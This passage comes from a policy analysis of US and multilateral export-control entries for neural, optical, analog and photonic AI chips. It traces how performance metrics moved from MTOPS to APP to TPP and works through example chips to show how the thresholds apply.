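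The Wassenaar Arrangement took over the entry, and both its 1998 list and the American list of 2001, *Category 4*, name the same three kinds of computer. BIS revised 50 entries in 2018, including 4A004, according to the Federal Register (2018), and the entry still names all three kinds.

In 2001 the American list also had a neighbouring entry, 4A002, for "hybrid computers", which combine analog and digital processing. It covered hybrids that contained a controlled digital computer, or whose converters had at least 32 channels and met thresholds for precision and speed. By 2026 the entry had been removed, though controls remained on analog and hybrid computers for rockets and missiles. The removed entry would have been the most natural starting point for controlling analog AI chips.

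### What the definitions cover today

The legal definition of a systolic array computer does not describe what engineers call a systolic array, which is a grid of simple arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbours at each clock tick. Google built its AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), around such a grid, with 65,536 multipliers in the first version. The neural network's weights stay in place while the inputs move across the grid and the running totals move down.

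Entry 4A004 instead requires that the flow and modification of data be "dynamically controllable at the logic gate level by the user". A TPU's user chooses which matrices to multiply but can't rearrange the gates, so on a literal reading the TPU falls outside the entry. The wording better fits a computer made of field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic the owner can rewire. But owners usually rewire them between jobs, and "dynamically" may mean during a job.

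A neural computer has to "mimic the behavior of a neuron or a collection of neurons" and have a "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" based on previous data. Loihi, a spiking research chip from Intel, has circuits that adjust its weights in response to earlier spikes, so it probably qualifies. A strict reader could object that the chip must also change the number of connections, though setting a weight to zero in effect removes one. IBM's TrueNorth, another spiking chip, imitates neurons as plainly as Loihi does, but it probably fails the second half of the definition because it can't learn by itself and runs networks that engineers have trained on other machines. The legal difference between the two chips depends on whether they learn, which has little to do with how well either could run a large AI model.

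To count as an optical computer, a machine must use light to represent data, and its "computational logic elements" must be "based on directly coupled optical devices". A photonic accelerator might multiply with light but keep its weights and results in electronic memory. The memory alone wouldn't exempt it, because the definition doesn't mention memory. "Directly coupled" presumably means that light passes from one device to the next without becoming an electrical signal on the way. Light may pass through several elements in a row during a single multiplication, which an official could call direct coupling. But after each layer of the network, detectors turn the light into current, and electronics carry out the remaining steps. The optical elements also do multiplication, which is not obviously "logic". Read literally, the definition probably excludes this accelerator, though it would cover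 an all-optical machine.

Neither BIS nor the EU appears to have published guidance on how these definitions apply to a modern AI chip, and there doesn't seem to be a public licensing record that settles the question. BIS classifies products for exporters who ask, but it normally keeps the answers confidential. In 2023 it added a paragraph for 4A004 computers that also reach the limits for advanced AI hardware, so it evidently thinks a machine can be both, but the paragraph gives no examples.

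### Neural network circuits and optical circuits

A related control in the electronics category covers chips instead of whole computers. The Bureau of Export Administration's 1994 rule set numerical limits for most kinds of integrated circuit in entry 3A01, now 3A001. It controlled field-programmable gate arrays, for instance, above 30,000 gates. Two items further down, the entry listed "Neural network integrated circuits" with no limit or definition. That item remained on the American and EU lists into the 2020s.

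Taken literally, the line would cover a TPU, Loihi and probably most analog AI chips, since all of them are integrated circuits for neural networks. It could also cover the neural circuits inside an ordinary phone processor. Chip companies sell huge numbers of these processors to Chinese phone makers, which suggests that neither exporters nor officials read the line that way. In the early 1990s the phrase may have meant a chip with artificial neurons built into its circuits, rather than a fast multiplier that happens to run neural networks. But that is a guess, and a company that relied on it would be taking a legal risk.

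The 1994 rule was more precise about optical circuits. It controlled those for signal processing if they had an internal laser diode, an internal light detector and waveguides (channels that guide light). These criteria are easier to apply than "directly coupled", but also easier to avoid. Many photonic AI chips take their light from a laser outside the chip, so this control would not cover them, however fast they were.

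### From MTOPS to 64-bit arithmetic

Entry 4A003, for digital computers, has had a different problem. Its threshold is clear, but officials have had to keep changing it and eventually had to replace the measure itself. The original measure was composite theoretical performance, counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula on the Wassenaar Arrangement's 1998 list starts with the rate at which each processing unit works and adjusts it for word length, the number of bits in the numbers it handles:

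theoretical performance = rate × (1/3 + word length / 96)

The bracket equals 1 for 64-bit numbers, so the operation counts in full, and 0.42 for 8-bit numbers. Further rules combined the units, with discounts that depended on whether they shared memory, how many there were and how fast their links were.

The limit for digital computers rose more than a hundredfold between 1994 and 2002, doubling about every 14 months. After the measure changed, the limit rose again by a factor of 93, but this took twenty years.

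| Year | Limit for digital computers |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 260 MTOPS |
| 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 6,500 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops |
| 2022 | 29 weighted teraflops |
| 2026 | 70 weighted teraflops |

These are the limits in force in selected years, so other increases may have come in between. The United States also raised related limits, including the threshold in its definition of a supercomputer, which went from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994 (Federal Register, 1994). In 2000 it raised a limit for software and technology to 33,000 MTOPS. The reason given for the 2002 increase was "rapid technological advances and controllability factors" (Federal Register, 2002). "Controllability" presumably refers to whether a control could still stop anyone from getting the machines.

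By 2006 the measure was failing in a way that a higher limit couldn't fix. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) said that MTOPS rated large groups of cheap processors as equal to special-order supercomputers. Officials worried most about vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and were better at some military calculations. Cheap processors had gained instructions for sound and video that worked on short numbers, and counting these could overstate a machine's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. Export rules had also begun to worry owners of personal computers, who were asking the government for advice.

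The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), ignores short numbers altogether:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

Each R is the peak rate at which one processor adds and multiplies floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations per second. Each W is a weight, 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops. BIS called the 0.3 a rough approximation, based on how the two types of machine had compared across a range of applications.

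BIS had considered other measures since 1999, including a simple count of processors and formulas that included memory speed or the links between processors. It rejected them because they were hard to define or would have required more confidential data from manufacturers. The same objections could apply to a measure for analog or photonic chips, whose useful speed also depends on how quickly data moves in and out.

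The new limits depended partly on forecasts. Wassenaar members set the limit for software and technology at 0.04, based on what manufacturers expected to be making by the end of 2007. BIS's example was a 4-gigahertz dual-core Intel Itanium processor with a score of 0.0384, but the fastest Itanium Intel was selling at the end of 2007 ran at 1.66 gigahertz. If officials can be this wrong about an established product line two years ahead, a threshold for a photonic chip that nobody sells yet will be mostly guesswork.

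Replacing the measure was slow, partly because it was written into law. A 1997 act named composite theoretical performance as the measure and required the president to report to Congress 60 days before changing the performance level for sales to certain countries. This was a mild form of metric lock-in, since the report was enough to let the change go ahead.

### The A100 and chips that score zero

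Counting only 64-bit arithmetic made sense in 2006, when the main concern was scientific computing for uses such as weapons research. Neural networks later turned out to work well with short numbers, which BIS no longer counted.

Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs 9.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second in its ordinary arithmetic units. Multiplying by 0.9 gives an APP of 8.7, well under the 2022 limit of 29. The A100 also has units for matrix arithmetic, and counting them raises its peak 64-bit rate to 19.5 trillion and its APP to 17.6, still under the limit. The 0.9 weight may be too high, because it applies only to vector processors, which the rules define as having registers that hold at least 64 numbers of 64 bits each. Nvidia's chips process work in groups of 32, so the A100's weight should arguably be 0.3, which would lower its APP to 2.9, or 5.9 with the matrix units.

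If the links in a server with eight A100s let the chips share memory, their scores add up. Depending on the same two choices, the server would have an APP of 23 to 140. The old control could therefore cover the server but not the same eight chips exported separately.

None of these scores reflects what makes the A100 useful for AI. It can perform 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and APP counts none of them. MTOPS would have counted each at 0.42, so the chip's 8-bit arithmetic would have contributed more than ten times as much as its 64-bit arithmetic. MTOPS had other faults, and nobody in 2006 could have been expected to keep it for the sake of neural networks. But when officials dropped it, they stopped counting operations on short numbers, and they later needed a new score to count them in the US rule on AI chips.

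For a low-precision analog chip, the APP formula is even less informative. If a processor can't handle 64-bit floating-point numbers, the rules set its rate to zero. A chip that performs a thousand trillion 8-bit multiplications per second therefore has an APP of 0.9 × 0 = 0. A TPU, which is digital but has no 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, also scores zero. To match the 53 bits of precision in a standard 64-bit number, an analog chip would have to control a current to about one part in nine thousand trillion, and the errors in the earlier crossbar example were about one part in eighty. APP is also defined for digital computers, so an analog chip may not fall under 4A003 at all.

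### Whether a dormant entry is worth keeping

Defenders of an entry like 4A004 can argue that it imposes little burden while nobody sells the product and gives governments legal authority if someone starts selling it. This argument is stronger than it was in the 1990s, because if Wassenaar members deleted the entry now, they might never agree to restore it. A government that already has the entry in national law could also publish an interpretation of "optical computer" faster than it could negotiate a new control.

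The direct burden does seem low, although there are no public figures on how many licences companies have sought under 4A004. But related entries control the software and technology for developing these machines, so the American rules on sharing technology with foreign staff apply here too. Published research is exempt, but a start-up or university group working privately on a neuromorphic chip that learns could need a licence to hire foreign staff. It would have to decide whether it needed one from a definition that officials have not explained in public. This uncertainty would lead careful laboratories to pay for legal advice without changing what careless ones do.

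4A004 also gives governments less legal authority than it appears to. To restrict AI chips in 2022, the United States wrote new entries with a new score, because 4A004 did not cover the chips it wanted to restrict. A government could try to stretch the old definitions, but companies that had exported similar products for years without a licence would have good grounds to object.

A definition by kind can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Every few years the limit in 4A003 began to catch ordinary computers, and the complaints forced officials to review it. Entry 4A004 catches so little that it has prompted no such complaints. In the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a panel of computer specialists criticised the "rigorous and cumbersome" controls on high-performance computers and suggested a procedure that could proactively remove some classes of product from the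 lists. A similar procedure would suit dormant entries, though its main purpose would be to check whether the definition still describes anything engineers are building.

Keeping 4A004 is therefore easier to defend than copying it. Deleting it would give up wording that may be impossible to negotiate again, and the entry has probably done little harm so far. Neither reason would justify vague terms in a new entry for photonic or analog chips. Its drafters could test the wording on existing chips before adopting it and publish the results, so that a company with a photonic accelerator and electronic memory would know whether it needed a licence.

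## The US chip rule that named photonic, analog and spiking chips

Entry 4A004 defines neural and optical computers by kind and has no threshold. In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) instead wrote a new entry, 3A090, that gave a score to any chip able to do the arithmetic of a neural network, whether it worked with digital logic, electric currents, light or spikes. The wording on analog chips took effect on 21 October and lasted less than thirteen months. Since then, purely analog chips have been outside the entry, however fast they are.

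### What the 2022 entry covered

A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting its working memory, and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The data-exchange condition made sense for GPUs because training a large AI model takes many chips that constantly share results.

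An analog current has no bit length, so BIS used 8 as the bit length for "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" units and multiplied the number of operations by it to get the score. A multi-level unit uses memory cells that hold one of several values instead of just 0 or 1. If a chip mixed digital and analog units, the exporter added their scores.

The entry counted the operations of "primitive computational units", defined as anything that takes one or more inputs and produces one or more outputs, with or without adjustable weights. BIS's examples included artificial neurons, spiking units and units based on photonics. They also included memristors, which are resistors that remember past currents and so can store a weight, and spintronics, which uses a magnetic property of electrons called spin. Because the definition depended on a unit's function, not its material, it would have covered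 a new physical medium without an amendment. Exporters also didn't have to decide whether optical devices were "directly coupled", as they do under 4A004.

In the section introducing the entry, BIS did not explain why it included these technologies. It had consulted its technical advisory committees but published the entry as an interim rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The new licence requirement did not cover sharing technology with foreign staff inside the United States, so it put less pressure on start-ups and laboratories than 4A004 does.

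### The 2023 rewrite

The entry's weak point was the word "operation". Companies complained that the rule didn't define it and that the industry had no consistent definition either. One commenter pointed out that the rule counted "bit-manipulation operations", which could mean almost any data processing, and asked how to treat a component for an internet router. Another asked how to score a programmable chip that calculates nothing until its owner configures it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered writing a guide for exporters but decided to simplify the entry instead.

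The new version took effect on 17 November 2023. It covers chips with "one or more digital processing units" and scores them by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because chipmakers conventionally count each step as two operations. It then multiplies by the bit length of the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies. The new formula changed little for GPUs. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992 under either version, just above the limit.

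BIS also removed the data-transfer condition, which Nvidia had got around by slowing the links on a chip for China. It added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. The strictest tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. A lower tier covers some less dense chips.

None of this explains why analog units disappeared. BIS didn't mention them in its replies to comments on 3A090 or in its account of the new text, and it doesn't appear to have given a reason since. Officials may have thought analog chips were too far from competing with GPUs to justify the extra wording. They may also have found that a formula based on multiply-accumulate steps and bit length didn't fit analog chips. The omission was probably intentional, since BIS drafted the notes with an advisory committee of computer specialists,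 and the old text had used "digital" and "analog" as opposites. But BIS described its changes carelessly. It called the new thresholds an expansion of the controls, which was true for GPUs but not for analog chips. It also told one commenter that it was keeping the data-transfer condition, which is missing from the new text of 3A090.

Some other controls still apply to analog chips. A lesser entry, 3A991, covers otherwise unlisted chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second, and its wording is not limited to digital units. However, it mainly restricts sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea, and most buyers in China can receive these chips without a licence. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain advanced chips, and a note says that "computers" include analog and hybrid ones. The note has little effect, because a computer falls under 4A090 only if one of its chips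 reaches the 3A090 limit.

### Chips that are partly digital

Almost every analog or photonic AI chip is a hybrid, because it needs converters and usually some digital logic. According to the eCFR, the entry still contained the phrase "digital processing units" in August 2026. The entry doesn't define the phrase, and BIS doesn't seem to have published guidance on how it applies to hybrids.

Suppose a chip has digital units with a TPP of 1,000 and analog units that would add 4,000 if they counted. The entry's opening words apply the limit to the digital units, which suggests that the chip scores 1,000 and needs no licence. But the definition of TPP requires exporters to add up "all processing units on the integrated circuit", and omits the word "digital". On that reading, the digital units bring the chip within the entry and the analog units then count too, for a score of 5,000. The entry's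 list of examples also still includes "in-memory processors", many of which are analog.

The narrower reading seems more natural, since BIS deleted the paragraph that had told exporters to add digital and analog scores together. Still, a company that relied on that reading could be wrong by a factor of five. The company could ask BIS for a classification, but a confidential answer wouldn't help other companies. The EU's control list also uses the phrase "digital processing units", so European exporters may have the same problem.

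### One analog array under both formulas

The two formulas can give quite different results for the same analog hardware. An example would be a crossbar with 256 inputs, 256 outputs and 65,536 weights that updates every output 100 million times a second.

Under the 2022 entry, a unit performed 2N − 1 operations each time it updated an output from N inputs, and each adjustable weight counted as an input. If each column of the crossbar is one unit, it has 256 inputs and 256 weights, so N is 512:

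2 × 512 − 1 = 1,023 operations per output

1,023 × 256 outputs × 100 million = 26.2 trillion operations per second

26.2 × 8 = 210

For TPP, each weight takes part in one multiply-accumulate step per update. If the converters that feed the array use 8-bit numbers, the calculation is:

65,536 × 100 million = 6.55 trillion steps per second

2 × 6.55 × 8 = 105

The 2022 score is twice as high because it counts the weights as inputs. To produce one output, the column performs 256 multiplications and 255 additions, or 511 operations, which is 2N − 1 with N equal to 256. With the weights included, the formula gives about twice as many operations as the array performs, and it isn't clear whether the drafters intended this.

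The 2022 text can also be read as treating each cell of a crossbar as an "analog multiplier unit", one of the examples BIS listed. A cell has one input and one weight, so N is 2 and each update takes three operations. This gives a third possible score for the whole array, 157. The companies that found the count ambiguous were right, and analog chips may have been the most ambiguous case.

| Method | Score of one array | Arrays needed to reach 4,800 |
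|---|---|---|
| 2022 entry, each column as a unit | 210 | 23 |
| 2022 entry, each cell as a unit | 157 | 31 |
| TPP at 8 bits | 105 | 46 |
| TPP at 4 bits | 52 | 92 |

In 2022, a chip with 23 arrays would have needed a licence only if it also met the data-transfer condition. With 8-bit numbers, each array takes in and puts out 51 gigabytes per second. If all of this data crossed the edge of the chip, the total would be about 1,180 gigabytes per second, nearly twice the limit. But a chip that holds a whole neural network passes most results directly from one array to the next, so its outside traffic could be a small fraction of that total.

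An in-memory chip's TPP also depends heavily on how much it can store, because every memory cell is also a multiplier. The 46 arrays that reach a TPP of 4,800 hold only about 3 million weights, while even a small language model has billions. A chip that held 3 billion weights and worked at the same speed and precision would have a TPP of 4.8 million, a thousand times the limit. It could never sustain that rate for one user, because a network's layers run one after another and most arrays would be idle. But TPP is based on theoretical peak performance, so the idle arrays would count in full.

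### How many bits an analog operation has

The TPP figures above assume a bit length. In a digital chip, the design sets this length, and an 8-bit multiplier distinguishes exactly 256 values. An analog current can take any value in its range, but noise makes nearby values impossible to tell apart, so the number of useful bits depends on how many levels remain distinguishable. In the earlier crossbar example, the error of about one part in eighty corresponds to a little over 6 bits.

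The number of useful bits is not fixed, because the noise varies and the operator can trade speed for precision. Averaging four readings halves random noise and so adds one bit, but takes four times as long. The 256 × 256 array has a TPP of 52 at full speed with 4 useful bits, but the same hardware has a TPP of 16 when slowed down to reach 5 bits.

Even an official who ignored noise would have several bit lengths to choose from. The converters that feed the array might use 8 bits, while each memory cell stores only 16 levels, or 4 bits. Adding up 256 products of 8-bit numbers exactly would take 24 bits, but the output converter might keep only 8. TPP uses the bit length of the longer number in the multiplication, which here is the 8-bit input. But many in-memory chips feed in a number one bit at a time and combine the results digitally. Each analog step then has a 1-bit input, so TPP would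 use the memory cell's bit length instead.

The control list already addresses a similar problem for equipment that converts analog signals to digital ones. It defines resolution as the number of bits in the digital output, and the eCFR text expressly excludes the "effective number of bits", which accounts for noise. BIS could adopt the same rule for analog AI chips. Anyone could then read the figure from a datasheet, though it would overstate the precision of noisy chips.

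In 2022, BIS multiplied by 8, which was cruder but similarly prevented a maker from lowering the score by describing its chip as less precise. Eight was a reasonable choice because neural networks often work well with 8-bit numbers. The ambiguity that companies complained about was mostly in the operation count, and BIS could have fixed that without removing analog chips.

### A vision chip that scores above an H200

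A clear count would still not show whether a chip is useful for the purposes that worry governments. ACCEL, which researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing described in the journal Nature in October 2023, recognises images. Light from a scene passes through an etched mask, which does most of the calculation, and an analog electronic circuit does the rest. The team reported a speed of 4,600 trillion operations per second. If each operation counts as 4 bits, the score is:

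4,600 × 4 = 18,400

Nvidia's H200, a GPU that companies use to train and run large language models, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has a TPP of about 15,800. ACCEL has a higher TPP but can't train or run a language model. Its mask can't be changed after it is made, so most of the calculation is the same for every image. The team tested it on small tasks, such as sorting pictures into three classes.

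The huge number comes from counting the passage of light as arithmetic. Light from each point of the scene spreads to many points behind the mask, and a computer would need an enormous number of multiplications to reproduce the result. Counted the same way, an ordinary glass lens performs trillions of operations per second. The 2022 definition would have allowed this way of counting, because a primitive computational unit could have "zero or more modifiable weights", and a mask with fixed weights has no modifiable ones.

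Even so, neither version of the entry would be likely to cover a chip like ACCEL. With the multiplier of 8, its score in 2022 would have been 36,800, but that version covered only chips that could exchange 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, which a chip used mainly for image recognition does not need to do. Since 2023, its analog operations have not counted towards the score. If BIS put analog units back into the present entry, an American company with a similar camera chip could need a licence, because the data-transfer condition is gone. That condition was easy for Nvidia to design around, but it did separate chips that can work together on a large model from fast devices with a narrow purpose.

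### Chip area and memory bandwidth

BIS added performance density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches the density limit of 5.92 if its area is 270 square millimetres or less. But the calculation counts only the area of logic chips made with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon. Manufacturers generally use such transistors in processes of about 16 nanometres and below. A chip made wholly with an older process has no area to divide by, so it has no performance density. It needs a licence under the strictest tier only if its TPP reaches 4,800.

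This exemption makes sense for GPUs, because a GPU made with an old process is slow and uses a lot of power. But photonic and analog chips depend less on small transistors. For example, the channels that guide light in a photonic chip are typically hundreds of nanometres wide, and a newer process can't shrink them much. A buyer could therefore combine three photonic chips with a TPP of 1,600 each, which is the workaround that performance density was meant to prevent.

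If photonic operations count, a hybrid's need for a licence could depend on the part that does the least arithmetic. Suppose a photonic chip with a TPP of 1,600 shares a package with a digital controller of 50 square millimetres. If the controller uses a modern process, only its area counts, and the density is 1,600 ÷ 50 = 32, far above the limit. If it uses an older process, the package has no density.

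BIS has since added a test that counts transistors instead of operations. Under its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a factory has to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under the strictest tier of 3A090. It can overcome the presumption if an approved designer vouches for the chip's scores or an approved packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The measure helps guard against false declarations, and the scheduled increases help keep the threshold from becoming outdated. But the presumption also applies only to advanced manufacturing processes, and a transistor count leaves out light guides and memristors.

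A more recent rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), uses memory bandwidth. Officials no longer presume denial for every advanced chip bound for China. They review license applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to its DRAM, the standard type of working memory. The H200 meets both limits, but exporters must also satisfy conditions on supply, security and testing.

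Memory bandwidth is a good measure for GPUs. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, a GPU must read the model's weights from memory. The H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes per second. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights occupies 70 gigabytes, so the chip can generate at most about 69 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is.

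An in-memory chip avoids this bottleneck. NorthPole, an IBM chip for running neural networks, stores the weights in 192 megabytes of on-chip memory and reads them at 13,000 gigabytes per second, according to *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026). That is twice the limit, but none of it counts because the on-chip memory isn't DRAM. A chip therefore looks more harmless under this measure the less it relies on external memory.

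Other rules are also starting to use these measures, which could make them even harder to replace. A US tariff note republished by the customs firm GOMSA (2026) uses TPP and DRAM bandwidth to define the chips it covers, and the H200 falls within one of its ranges. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* lets a single buyer receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million per year without a licence, the equivalent of about 1,700 H200s. If BIS replaced TPP in 3A090, it would have to recalculate this quota, and the tariff would still use TPP unless other officials amended it.

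### The argument against counting operations

Kashif and colleagues object to thresholds based on arithmetic, arguing that they assume more operations mean more capability. A neuromorphic chip may do the same task with far fewer operations, so a threshold could miss it. The wording of TPP gives them some support. A simple spiking chip adds but never multiplies, so a literal reader could give it a TPP of zero, even if all its circuits are digital. The 2022 entry would have counted its additions.

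Their main evidence is weaker. It comes from a test in which IBM's researchers ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards. The cards produced 28,356 tokens per second using 672 watts, or 42 tokens per second for each watt. The figure for Nvidia's H100 GPU was 0.58, which makes NorthPole about 73 times as efficient.

However, NorthPole was handling 28 requests at once and the H100 only one. A GPU is very inefficient with a single request because it reads all the model's weights to produce one token. With 28 requests, it can use each weight it reads for 28 tokens. If the H100's output rose in proportion at the same power, which is the best case for the GPU, NorthPole's advantage would fall from 73 times to about 2.6 times. NorthPole also did its arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, while the H100 used 16-bit numbers for the values passing through the network. NorthPole may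 well be more efficient, but this comparison doesn't show by how much.

NorthPole is also a poor example of a chip that an operation count fails to capture, because it is digital and does ordinary multiply-accumulate steps instead of sending spikes. IBM's published speed of about 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives a TPP of roughly 1,600 to 1,700. Dividing that by the chip's area of about 800 square millimetres gives a density of about 2. NorthPole seems to fall outside 3A090 because these numbers are too low. Even the lower tier requires a density of at least 3.2 for a chip with that TPP.

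Defenders of operation counts reply to critics that a simple score is enforceable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that regulators focus on computing power because governments can detect it, restrict access to it and quantify it. An exporter can work out TPP from a datasheet before shipping, and an official can check the calculation without owning the chip. A benchmark, by contrast, requires a laboratory, working software and agreement on what to run.

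This is a good reason to keep TPP for GPUs. The computing power of analog chips is much harder to quantify, and the same array can score from 52 to 210. A simple score is possible only if the government chooses a convention, such as multiplying by 8, and accepts that it is partly arbitrary. That score would be tolerable as a first check for deciding which chips deserve a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for refusing a licence, since the same arithmetic puts ACCEL above an H200.

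### Energy and time per token

Kashif and colleagues propose that regulators require makers of accelerators for small devices to publish how much energy their chips use per output on a standard benchmark. They report that Loihi 2, Intel's second spiking research chip, uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while a GPU uses 10 to 30 millijoules, at least 4,000 times as much. But recognising digits is such a small task that most of the GPU is idle, so the result is almost no guide to how the chips would compare on large AI models.

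Energy per token on a language model would be more relevant, but it still doesn't measure how much work a chip can do. A chip that produced one token an hour might use very little energy per token and be useless in a data centre. Time per token is a better measure, but the NorthPole test shows that it depends on the number of simultaneous requests and the precision of the arithmetic. A regulator would have to specify both, along with the model, the length of the text and the minimum quality of the answers.

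A company could still influence the result. It wants a chip to test well for advertising, but badly if it is trying to avoid an export licence. It could submit the chip with slow software and release a faster version after the sale. In an energy test, it could count the energy used by the laser, converters and cooling to make a photonic chip look inefficient, then leave them out of its advertising. TPP is less vulnerable to such manipulation because it uses the theoretical peak or the highest figure the maker claims.

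Software limits are also hard to maintain. In 2021 Nvidia sold a graphics card that slowed down when it detected cryptocurrency mining, but within weeks the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. An export rule would therefore have to test chips with such limits switched off, or require makers to build the limits permanently into the hardware.

### Measured GPU equivalents

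A more complete alternative is to run the same workloads on a new chip and a reference GPU, then express the new chip's performance in GPU equivalents. If an A100 takes ten hours to train a specified model to a specified accuracy and a photonic chip takes five, the photonic chip counts as two A100s. The laboratory would need a separate score for running a trained model, because many analog chips can do that but can't train one. ACCEL would score zero on language workloads. The laboratory could score a spiking chip by its results, without having to define what counts as an operation.

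The choice of workloads would be the main weakness. If the government published them in full, a company could design a chip that performed badly on those models and well on similar ones. If it kept them secret, exporters could not know in advance whether they needed a licence. As a compromise, the government could publish the type of model and the limit but let the laboratory vary the model's size and structure. Officials would also have to replace the workloads regularly as AI methods changed, or the test would itself become a case of metric lock-in.

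New chips also usually have immature software. A better compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for a chip, could double a chip's measured speed without any change to the hardware. A low result should therefore expire after a set period or after a major software release. Retesting would burden small companies, which is a good reason to limit the tests to chips that TPP doesn't work for and leave GPUs under the existing formula.

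The January 2026 rule could provide a group of testers. Before a chip in this programme goes to China, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must check samples from every shipment. The laboratory may not have a stake in any company involved, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can disqualify it at any time. It confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, speed of links to other chips and amount of memory in the package. Exporters must also report peak power, but the rule doesn't list it among the figures for the laboratory to confirm. Laboratories could also test energy use or the time to complete a workload, but this would require much more skill with unfamiliar chips. Because the exporter pays for the testing, it would be safer for BIS to choose the laboratory.

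Counters built into the chips could not replace the laboratories. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations and power use, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. A counter would also have little to record in an analog array, which has no separate steps. It could count the conversions at the array's edges, which would show how often the array was used but not how precise its results were.

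BIS could combine a simple count of operations with a workload test. It could presume that a chip needs a licence if its score is above a low limit, multiplying analog operations by 8 and including spiking additions in the score. The maker could then overcome the presumption with a laboratory result. BIS already asks something similar of chip factories. The maker of a camera chip like ACCEL would need one test to show that the chip can't run a language model. A company whose chip could really compete with the GPU would gain nothing by avoiding the test, because the chip would still be presumed to need a licence. The arrangement could still miss a chip that did a lot of useful work with very few countable operations, so BIS would also need the power to order a test of a chip below the limit.

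## How close these chips are to competing with GPUs

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a photonic, analog or neuromorphic chip beats a current data-centre GPU at running a large language model. The best results of 2025 and 2026 come from much smaller tasks, and the largest claimed advantages are projections for hardware that doesn't exist yet. But the chips are improving, and most don't need the most advanced factories, so China could make them despite Western controls on chipmaking equipment.

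### Photonic processors

In April 2025 two companies described photonic processors in the same issue of Nature. Lightmatter, an American company, stacked four photonic arrays, each with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, on control chips from a 12-nanometre process. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, give its speed as 65.5 trillion operations per second, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light:

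65.5 ÷ 79.6 = 0.82 trillion operations per second per watt

Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second at up to 400 watts, or 0.78 trillion per watt. Lightmatter's processor is therefore about as efficient and a fifth as fast. This comparison may still overstate its performance. It uses a 16-bit format in which a block of numbers shares one scale factor, but the light itself multiplies simpler numbers of limited precision, and the A100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers.

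The 78 watts covers the package, including its control chips, but apparently not the two Intel processors that run each server. An academic review, *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), lists the efficiency as 65.5 trillion operations per second per watt. That is eighty times too high, evidently because someone mistook the total speed for the speed per watt.

The accuracy of Lightmatter's processor is more impressive than its speed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it reached 97.8 per cent of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic without any retraining of the network. It also played Atari games, classified film reviews and, according to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*, generated text in the style of Shakespeare. But the image network, ResNet-18, has only about 11 million weights. The review classifier, a miniature version of the 2018 language model BERT,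 has about 4 million. A language model with 70 billion weights is about 6,000 times larger than ResNet-18.

The other Nature paper came from Lightelligence, a Chinese company that also employs Liu and colleagues. Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025), in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*, described PACE, which has a 64 × 64 array and a 28-nanometre control chip. At its top speed of a billion cycles per second, it performs:

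2 × 64 × 64 × 1 billion = 8.2 trillion operations per second

PACE's speed is about one seventy-sixth of the A100's 8-bit speed. Its average precision is 7.61 bits, and each multiplication takes 3 nanoseconds. Its main task was the Ising problem, a search for the lowest-energy arrangement of objects that can each point up or down. PACE solved it about a hundred times faster than GPUs. However, the problem had at most 64 variables, so most of a GPU would sit idle. Each step also needs the result of the previous one, so a short delay matters more than a high total speed. Lightelligence itself describes PACE's energy efficiency as comparable to that of electronic chips. Its successor, PACE 2, has a 128 × 128 array and more than 40,000 photonic devices.

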